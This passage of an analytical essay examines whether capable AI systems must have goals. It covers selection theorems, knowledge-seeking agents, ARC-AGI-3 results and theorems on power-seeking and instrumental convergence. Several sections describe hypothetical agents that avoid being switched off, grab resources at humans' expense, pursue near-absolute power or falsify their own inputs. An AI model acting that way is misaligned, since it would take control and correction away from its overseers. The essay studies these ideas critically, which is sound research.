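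An agent also needs memory. Suppose a closed door has a 90% chance of opening if nobody has locked it and a 10% chance if somebody has, and the two cases are equally common. A robot that doesn't remember whether the door was locked has to bet the same way in both cases, so its average regret is at least 0.44. If the tests fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter for each group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, though it doesn't require separate parts, since a single network could preserve all the distinctions.

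If hidden conditions can change in a way that reverses the right bet, the agent has to track which conditions hold. Nayebi compares the variables that do this to emotions in function, without making a claim about experience. They are the closest thing to a motive in these theorems, but they track facts about the agent's circumstances, and whoever designs the tests still decides what counts as a good bet.

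All these requirements depend on the tests. A robot doesn't need to remember the lock if no test involves it, and an agent can do well by always betting yes if the right answer is almost always yes. Nayebi sees this as the flaw in the good regulator theorem.

Agents in all these theorems face many goals or many bets. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a single fixed reward. They prove that in an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is best provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that varies between states. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so an agent with one goal may need to know very little about it.

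The proof starts by treating every possible environment as equally likely. Relabelling the actions can turn any policy into any other, so each of the 5²⁰ policies, including those that take the same action in every state, is best in an equal share of the environments. By this measure, even the nail through the greenhouse vent could carry information about the greenhouse, at least for someone who already knew that the nail was the best possible regulator. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take.

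### Who supplies the goal?

None of these theorems shows that a capable system must have a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals, Nayebi gives it bets, and Harwood and colleagues fix a reward in advance. Richens and colleagues also relate their procedure to two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure derives the world model from a policy and a goal, so the researcher has to know the goal at the start.

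Prediction and the pursuit of an objective can also be separate within a system. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls a world model descriptive, because it predicts what will follow from an action, and a planner normative, because it chooses actions to serve an objective. Planners with different objectives can use the same world model, and some video models make predictions without a planner.

Assuming low regret on many goals rules out some standing preferences. The robot has to open or shut the door as requested, and a robot that cared above all about open doors would fail when asked to shut one. But a weaker preference could survive. If δ is 0.1, the robot can give up a tenth of its possible success for something else it wants. It can also choose between equally good routes without any regret, perhaps always taking the one that passes its charger. The theorem also doesn't limit what the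 robot does when nobody has given it a goal.

### Would a short program contain a goal?

Inferring goals from competence requires a further premise. One candidate is that the shortest program for competent behaviour tends to be a search procedure plus an objective, and that training favours short programs. A program that searches for whatever scores best on a stored objective can be much shorter than one that memorises the right response to every situation. This argument goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which calls a trained system that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer and warns that its objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on.

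Whether this premise is true is part of a wider question, the agent structure problem. In a short 2019 post, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The wiki page *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture" with many precedents in earlier research. Wentworth described another version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress.

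Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes what a theorem connecting agent-like behavior to agent structure would have to include. A system behaves like an agent if it steers the world towards some outcome in a wide range of environments. It has the structure of an agent if it contains a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that picks the best result. Altair would run every policy in every environment and keep only those that perform well and have short descriptions. Limiting description length removes lookup tables, which grow exponentially with the length of the test. Ideally, one could then prove that the remaining policies must have more agent structure as the test gets longer and the required performance gets closer to perfect.

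The result would depend on the environments being varied. If every environment were a maze without loops, and the only aim were to reach the end, a very short policy would always succeed: follow the left wall. That policy contains neither a map nor a plan.

Altair says the claim that a broadly competent system must have agent structure isn't yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined the main terms precisely. A whole class of policies may perform perfectly without agent structure. A policy that does well by the tester's utility function may actually be pursuing a similar one. Arguments about dangerous goals inside trained models have mostly relied on informally counting the possible programs of each kind, and Altair hopes to replace these arguments with formal ones.

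Even if short programs tend to search, they needn't store the objective. A delivery robot in a town with 1,000 junctions, each with four exits, could use a table that gives the right exit at each junction, at 2 bits per entry. Or it could use a map, which takes about 40,000 bits, and a route-finding program, which might take another 2,000. The lengths depend on what the robot has to do.

| Task | Table | Search program |
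|---|---|---|
| Any destination in one town, on request | 2,000,000 bits | 42,000 bits |
| Always the post office, in one town | 2,000 bits | 42,000 bits |
| Always the post office, in 100 towns that each provide a map | 200,000 bits | 2,100 bits |

A search program is much shorter than a table when people choose the destinations, but it has no destination of its own. If the robot only ever goes to one post office, the table is shorter and there is no search. The shortest program is a search procedure with a stored goal only when the robot must pursue the same goal in many different towns without anyone telling it where to go. In the example, that goal takes up the last 100 of the program's 2,100 bits. A standing goal therefore follows only if short programs search and the same objective applies in many environments without anyone supplying it at the time. Training that rewards one kind of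 result across varied tasks may come close to meeting these conditions, and might favour systems that seek the reward itself.

The stored goal could still be the wrong one. If the post office is the only red building in each of the 100 towns, "go to the red building" works just as well and may take fewer bits. A preference for short programs would then favour a robot that goes to the red fire station in the next town.

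In practice, a program's running time matters as well as its length. A short search program can take a very long time to run, so a neural network that has to respond within a fixed number of steps may do better with a large collection of rules of thumb.

A more basic difficulty is that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra information, as Chollet points out, and a preference for short programs tends to remove it. For the robot that always goes to the same post office, the 2,000-bit table is the better choice until a road closes. Then only a robot with the 42,000-bit map can find another way.

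Developers can train a system only on the situations they have, and the shortest program that fits those situations may not be the one that copes best with new ones. This is true even if Altair's test, which includes every environment, would include towns with closed roads, where a policy without a map would fail. The extra information that helps with a closed road is also mostly about the town, and it would be just as useful for reaching the library. The need to prepare for surprises is therefore a reason to keep a map, but not to have a favourite destination.

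## Does learning without instructions require goals of one's own?

A robot that has to map a town itself must decide which street to explore first. Chollet's apple sorter makes no such decision, because someone else picks the photographs. A learner that gathers its own data has to prefer some experiments to others, unless it tries things at random, which is usually very slow. A lasting preference among experiments looks a lot like a goal, so Chollet's view of intelligence might imply goals after all.

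### Agents that seek only knowledge

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau worked out the purest case in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). Orseau's complaint about AIXI is that it isn't fully autonomous, because something outside it has to supply the rewards. A knowledge-seeking agent receives no rewards and simply explores its world as well as it can. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write its goal as a utility function:

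Utility = −(total prior weight of the environments that fit everything the agent has observed)

The agent starts with many hypotheses about its environment, and its utility rises as it rules them out. Suppose eight equally likely rules might govern a machine. Pulling a lever lights a lamp under four of the rules, so either result leaves four. Pressing a button sounds a buzzer under only one, so pressing it leaves one rule an eighth of the time and seven otherwise, or 6.25 on average. The agent pulls the lever because that rules out more hypotheses on average.

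This version works only in a world without randomness. Any particular pattern of static on a television rules out all the hypotheses that predicted a different pattern, so the agent's utility rises even though it has learned nothing useful. In an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent that maximises information gain:

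Information gain = uncertainty about the environment before an observation − uncertainty after it

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. Pulling the lever reduces it from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit, while pressing the button gains 0.54 bits on average. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair gains nothing, because every remaining hypothesis assigns heads and tails equal probability. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the first toss gains about 0.31 bits on average. After ten heads in a row, the next toss gains only about 0.005 bits on average, so the agent has little incentive to keep tossing.

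AIXI has to decide when to stop exploring and start collecting rewards. Knowledge-seeking agents never face that choice, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Like AIXI, though, they depend on a prior. *AIXIjs* (2017) calls knowledge an objective quantity only "up to a choice of model class and prior", so the most informative experiment could change with the choice of universal machine.

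### Is knowledge a coherent goal?

A single utility function represents the agent's preferences, and it is shorter than a function that just lists everything the agent did. The agent may still seem fickle. For example, it might read a book eagerly on Monday and ignore it on Tuesday, but only because a second reading would teach it nothing.

Ring and Orseau's version has a subtler problem. Its agent values only what it will know a fixed number of steps from now, so its preferences can reverse. If that number is ten days, then on day 1 the agent cares about day 11 and prefers a quick survey that yields 5 bits on day 11 to a thorough one that yields 8 bits on day 12. On day 2 it cares about day 12 and prefers the thorough survey. It might pay for the quick survey and then pay again to switch. The reversal disappears if the agent instead maximises what it learns by one fixed date, which *On the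 Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) allows. Knowledge can therefore be a coherent goal, but a designer has to choose the time horizon carefully.

Ring and Orseau also ask what different agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its sensory input with anything it likes. An agent that seeks reward would set its reward to the maximum. One that seeks a certain observation would show itself that observation. One that seeks correct predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent would gain little from the box, because it learns nothing about the world from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

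The prediction-seeker is relevant to porby's proposal for predictors without goals in the world. A language model that learns from a fixed collection of text can't make its task easier by avoiding surprises. If developers let it choose its own data and rewarded it for accuracy, it could improve its score by seeking out predictable surroundings, which would give it a reason to act on the world.

Seeking knowledge also gives an agent some familiar instrumental goals. It has to survive to keep learning, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make their agent "somewhat more timorous". Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that their agent avoids traps it could never leave. Better instruments, and the energy to run them, would presumably help as well. The formula gives no weight to what an experiment destroys, so such an agent might take apart a clock or a person to learn how they work.

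Orseau's agent has no teacher, but it does have a goal, which its designer wrote into its utility function. AIXI explores only to get later reward, as in the example with two buttons. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) similarly argues that ideal agents will discover curiosity for themselves wherever it helps them get reward. It argues that designers should still build curiosity into agents with limited computing power, because rewards may be too rare for such agents to discover its value in time. A preference among experiments can therefore be a final goal, a means to some other goal, or a shortcut that a designer installed.

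### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test for learners that have to gather their own data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games in which the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the controls, the rules or the objective. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

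Random play almost never completes a level. The designers aimed for a success rate below one in 10,000 attempts, although the rate is higher on some introductory levels. The program that won a 2025 preview contest, with a score of 12.58%, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and used those predictions to guide its search. This is a much cruder preference among experiments than Orseau's.

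The test has four components: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. For example, a game might show a blue square, some grey blocks and an empty yellow frame. The player presses keys to see what happens (exploration) and works out that the keys move the square and the grey blocks stop it (modelling). The player then guesses that the square belongs in the frame (goal-setting), finds a route and moves the square there (planning and execution).

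*ARC-AGI-3* defines goal-setting as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions", and adds that the agent must decide what to aim for based on "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". Taken literally, this means the test would partly measure whether an agent has a motive of its own. But the prompt for every model begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to discover what winning consists of, but the prompt already tells it to try to win. The game also confirms correct guesses by reporting how many levels the player has completed and whether the game is won (Banwait, 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*).

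ARC Prize's own descriptions of its games vary. Its prize announcement says the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". Its later analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, says that agents must identify target states "with only sparse rewards" and doesn't mention an intrinsic drive. The later wording fits the games better.

### How the scoring works

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a fairly efficient human took on first seeing the game:

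Level score = (human actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the fifth for 5/15.

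Suppose a system completes four of the five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions.

| Level | Weight | System's actions | Level score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 6.25% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 5/15 | Not completed | 0% | 0% |

Its score for the game is 16.7%, although it completed most of the levels. The final score is the average over all games. Because the formula squares the ratio, ordinary people don't score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

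Counting actions is a simpler way to measure experience than Chollet's 2019 formula. The designers try to control for prior knowledge by making every game new and relying only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. By July 2026 the record was 30.2%, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra effectively solved the test in September, at least in one setup. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at its highest effort setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many per level on average.

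In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100%. ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, which the table shows alongside the earlier scores. "Standard" is the minimal setup ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, and "adapted" is a setup that preserves a model's reasoning between moves.

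| Results from | Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's contest for open-source systems that run without an internet connection, with a score of 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

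### Why the setup matters so much

To play these games, a model needs a harness, software that sends it each picture, passes on its moves and determines how much of the past it can see. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI investigated and found two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single picture has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold only about 40 pictures.

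OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A player who keeps forgetting the rules has to rediscover them, which takes extra actions. Taking twice as many actions cuts a level's score to a quarter, so the scoring formula magnifies the effect of poor memory.

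Astra's results fit this explanation. In the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much effort the model put into reasoning about each move. In the adapted setup, where Astra could build on its earlier reasoning, the score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort.

How a harness presents the game can matter as much as memory. Banwait gave an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first level of one game. Given the grid as raw numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. With an image and a description of the layout, it needed 12 actions, and when it could also write and run code, it needed 6. This was a single trial, but it suggests that some low scores reflect trouble seeing the game rather than trouble learning it.

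Constantin (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the two September scores in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The criticism would be fair if the harness had contained hints about the games. One handmade harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another, presumably because its designers' ideas suited only the first. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, but The Decoder reports that he told critics that general settings available to every customer are fair. The adapted setup uses such general settings. It is also closer to the human test, since nobody erased the players' thoughts after each move. The standard score is still useful as a measure of how well a model decides what to write down.

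Astra's score rose by 37 points when it could remember its reasoning, although nobody had given it a new motive. This suggests that a lack of intrinsic drive was not the main obstacle, since better memory should not have supplied one.

### Working out a goal and having one

A guest might watch her hosts play an unfamiliar card game, work out what counts as a winning hand, and then play well to be polite. She has inferred the game's goal, but she may not care about cards or ever play again. The models' results are evidence of the same ability to infer a goal. The designers chose each win condition, and the prompt included an instruction to pursue it. In terms of the selection theorems, the model is a goal-conditioned agent that receives an incomplete goal, "win", and has to fill in the details.

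A model could use the same skills to lose as quickly as possible if asked. But a model that had developed a lasting goal of putting squares in frames would keep doing so after the prompt changed, or when doing so no longer won the game.

People who think that this kind of learning does require goals can point out that "win" gives a player almost no guidance at first. Before the first level ends, the player has to decide that an empty frame is worth investigating and a grey block isn't. Something in the system has to make that choice, and it has to work across many games with different objectives. Training might well produce a general tendency to look for whatever counts as success and pursue it, just as the shortest program for the delivery robot in 100 towns stored its destination. Most of the world also provides less guidance than these games. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have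 "closed-ended mechanics and goals", whereas a scientist who chooses a research topic gets no message telling her that she has succeeded. A system that worked for years without instructions would need some standard of its own for what was worth doing.

The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a habit can guide a guess without being a motive. An association like the one that seems to have drawn Arghal and colleagues' model to a useless key may be enough to lead a system to investigate an empty frame, and it can help the system choose experiments during one game. People can also supply the standard in very general terms. "Win" was enough for more than 50 unfamiliar games, and "find out what is killing these trees" might be enough for a year of research.

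The second part, about training, is harder to dismiss. A model may not need a lasting goal to score 100%, but it may still have acquired one in training. Success at a game can't reveal this, since a model that has its own goal of winning would make the same moves as one that wins on request. A more informative experiment would put a model in a game with no win condition, without asking it to win. A system with a drive like that of Orseau's agent would keep exploring until there was nothing left to learn, while one that only adopts other people's goals would have no reason to act.

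## When do different goals call for the same means?

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent seeks information and Omohundro's chess robot is built to play chess, but both would have a reason to stay switched on. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that most goals would give an agent such reasons, but neither offered a proof. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim for simple environments that the agent can fully observe.

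### A choice between one end state and three

Suppose a robot has to choose between two paths. The left path leads to a switch that turns the robot off for good. The right path leads to a junction with three doors, each opening into a room where the robot will then stay. If we know nothing about the robot's goal, we can draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie beyond the junction, so the right path is best three times in four.

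The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Suppose we know the four rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, but not which reward goes with which end state. There are 24 ways to assign them. The 10 goes to being off in six of these and to one of the rooms in the other 18.

Future rewards also have to count. Turner and colleagues multiply each reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If γ is 0, only the next state matters, so the robot compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing at the junction, and each is higher half the time. If all the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the right path is best is 1/2 + γ/4. That is 62.5% when γ is 0.5, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

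### The general result

Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of one random reward. The junction has a power of 3/4, because the best of three random rewards averages 3/4. When the robot enters a room, its power falls to 1/2 because it no longer has a choice.

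The theorem relies on a symmetry. One action's options contain a copy of another's if swapping the labels of some states turns every future available after the second action into a future available after the first. In the example, swapping "off" with the first room does this. The same swap turns any reward function that makes being off best into one that makes the right path best. So among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour the right path as favour the left. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they say that most reward functions favour an action.

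If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, its route doesn't matter, so the symmetry has to hold only for the places where the agent could end up. Such an agent tends to avoid any state that it could never leave, as long as it could settle in several others. If being switched off is such a state, avoiding it is best under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If arbitrary rewards replace the game's usual score, avoiding the nearest ghost is still best under most of them, because a dead player can't reach any other state.

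Chance can break the symmetry. If each door led to a coin toss between two rooms, swapping labels wouldn't turn the certainty of being off into a coin toss, so the theorem wouldn't apply. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which most reward functions would do better on a path that gains less power. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, and a few that benefit enormously can raise it.

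### Agents that are far from optimal

No real system always finds the best action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore considers any procedure that turns settings, such as a reward function, into a choice. A procedure is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if some rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. If *n* rearrangements do this without producing the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. For the robot, we can swap the reward for being off with the reward for any of the three rooms, so at least three times as many settings lead to a room as to being off.

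The theorem applies even to procedures that choose badly. A robot that always chose the lowest reward, as WorstFish chooses the worst move, would also go right three times in four. But a robot that always went left, whatever the rewards, wouldn't be retargetable, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player avoids traps and collects items. DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the value of the items can't make it leave. A better algorithm might find a sword a few rooms away. If that algorithm stays in the first room, it must be because the key there is worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. A useful algorithm can learn many different tasks, so people can direct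 it toward many different outcomes.

This part of the argument is speculative, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge, but it is plausible. Even so, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a behavior of the trained system. The theorem is about how many settings would produce a power-seeking system, but people don't choose settings at random.

### Changing the distribution of goals

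Suppose the robot's designers train it to turn itself off when its work is done. The training sometimes succeeds, producing a robot that assigns a reward of 1 to being off and 0 to everything else. When the training fails, the rewards are random, as before. For a very patient robot, the results depend on how often training succeeds.

| Training succeeds | Right path is best | Power when off | Power at the junction |
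|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One time in three | 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Nine times in ten | 7.5% | 0.95 | 0.075 |
| Always | 0% | 1 | 0 |

The distribution of goals affects both what the robot is likely to do and which state counts as powerful. If every robot wants only to be off, then being off is the most powerful state by definition. Turner and colleagues point out this dependence. Their theorem still holds because it also counts the rearranged distributions, in which the robot is trained to want one of the three rooms instead, and three of the four distributions favour the right path. But the theorem gives each rearrangement the same weight, and they note that some may be much more likely than others. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, for example, but may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage power-seeking.

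### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this gap is too wide for the theorems to support predictions of catastrophe. He observes that an agent acts on its own values, so the rearranged values matter only if the agent could easily have had them. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values favour one of the crimes. Adding more crimes to the list would increase that majority without making the person more dangerous.

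This is a good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast, though it may still help describe what happens when training fails. In the table, a robot whose training failed takes the right path three times in four, however rare such failures are. If training succeeds nine times in ten, 7.5% of robots will have a reason to avoid the switch, which would be a lot if one of them could do serious harm. This estimate assumes that failed training produces random goals, but real failures may produce goals closer to what the designers wanted.

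*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) also challenges counting states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the robot does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states where the robot could settle and the junction leads to three, random rewards make Dreamland the best destination 10 times out of 13. Thorstad argues that either developers can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do.

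Few people would expect Dreamland to work, since a robot that wanted paperclips would find none there. The second possibility is a serious problem for the theorem. Drawing rewards independently makes sense only if the agent might care about the differences between the states, and the theorem doesn't specify which differences those are. Describing being off as one state will give a different majority from describing it as ten, much as changing the universal machine can change how the same agents rank.

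Another objection is that the theorems don't support the conclusion people want to draw from them, because agents that pursue some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. They say they don't yet understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

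An earlier model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions made of bits, and the agent can ruin a bit in one region to restore a bit in another. If the agent values a bit in its factory at 3 and a bit where humans live at 1, it gains 2 from each transfer to the factory, so it strips the human region. Thorstad replies that these values are inputs to the model. If designers made the agent value bits in the human region more, the same theorem would imply that the agent strips its factory to benefit humans.

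Turner has also expressed reservations. An early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, softened the claim that agents seek out control over the future, because one of the relationships Turner had proved was "a bit tautological". In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner called maximising an objective an unnatural way to think about the kind of AI we want, partly because of the power-seeking results. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli warn that a reward function may not describe a trained system's goals at all, since reward changes a network during training but the network needn't end up trying to get reward. If so, we can't infer much about trained systems from a theorem about reward functions until someone shows how rewards shape their goals.

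### What random desires do and don't favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow starts from the same assumption of ignorance and finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has random desires. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the robot example. If the robot could choose directly among the four end states, each would be best a quarter of the time. The right path is best more often only because it keeps three of them available for a later choice.

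Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards keeping more choices for later. The second is towards preserving one's present desires, although Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that instrumental rationality requires this. The third is towards leaving less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose one outcome for certain or either of two gambles, each a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the strengths of its desires for the five outcomes follow the same bell curve, it will choose the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32% of the time. The certain outcome is chosen more often because the best of several options usually has an extreme value, and a gamble's value is less likely to be extreme since it is the average of two outcomes' values.

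These biases don't amount to a general tendency to seek survival, resources or greater intelligence. An agent that improves its own mind may find its later choices harder to predict, which leaves more to chance. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, which would delay the milk. Even a useful resource may not be worth pursuing. Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

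One could reply that becoming rich would have few downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. Gallow's answer is right if the downside is, say, that the agent dislikes interrupting its calculation of the digits of pi. It is less convincing if the downside is lost time or a risk of failure, because greater ability could reduce both for agents with very different desires.

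### When power can't rank the options

Tarsney tries to keep what is true in the idea without assuming rewards at every step. In this framework, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. It maximises expected utility, and its utilities for the outcomes are random. Tarsney assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to have a high utility, that no pattern of utilities is impossible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. The utilities don't have to be independent.

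An agent's position in the tree determines which gambles over final outcomes it can choose. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every gamble that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly meets this condition, because an agent that survives can usually get the same result as its own death by doing nothing. If the first position also lets the agent improve on every gamble in the second, whatever its goal, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Having extra money or energy may come close to meeting this stronger condition.

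Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither result applies. Tarsney also defines broader kinds of power, which ignore how outcomes are labeled, but proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents tend to choose. The proof uses two positions and four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

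| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If "more power" is supposed to predict which position an agent will choose, we can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. This is also a problem for Taylor's definition of intelligence as success at achieving convergent instrumental goals. To build a test on that definition, we would have to decide which position counts as the greater success, and no answer suits both agents.

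The prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Every agent that maximises expected utility ranks absolute power at least as high as any other position, whatever its goals. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to its best outcome and 0 to its worst, and expects 0.3 if it leaves things as they are. If a bid for near-absolute power has a 40% chance of success and failure leads to the worst outcome, the bid has an expected utility of nearly 0.4, so the agent will make it, though it would not if it already expected 0.9. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be little use for predicting how agents behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get anything close to absolute power, but more use for predicting agents whose abilities far exceed everyone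 else's.

Even absolute power doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings and are too meek to oppose any other suggestion, so each of them could get any pizza they wanted. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

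### What the intelligence measures supply

All these results assume an agent that already has a goal, and most also assume it cares about what happens after its next step. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence meets both conditions within each environment. The environment provides the reward and, because its total reward can't exceed 1, also determines how that reward is spread over time. An agent with the top score will therefore acquire energy, tools or allies wherever doing so raises its expected reward. This follows directly from maximising reward, without counting goals.

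The universal prior gives some goals more weight than others, so counting goals isn't enough to estimate how often such means help. Suppose four environments contain the robot's two paths, and each rewards a different end state. The right path is best in all of them except the one that rewards being off. If their programs are equally long, the right path is best in three-quarters of the environments by weight. If the program that rewards being off is two bits shorter than the others, it has four times the weight of each, and the right path's share falls to 3/7, or about 43%. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, so that choice can determine whether keeping options open is usually a good idea.

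Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency supplies much less. Each task has a scoring function, but the measure gives the system no goal that outlasts the task. It does reward something close to retargetability. When the fruit packer swapped the labels "sell" and "discard", an efficient learner could master the new task about as easily as the old one. By Turner and Tadepalli's reasoning, many of the scoring functions that someone could give such a learner would lead it to keep its options open. The people who train the learner choose which scoring function it receives.

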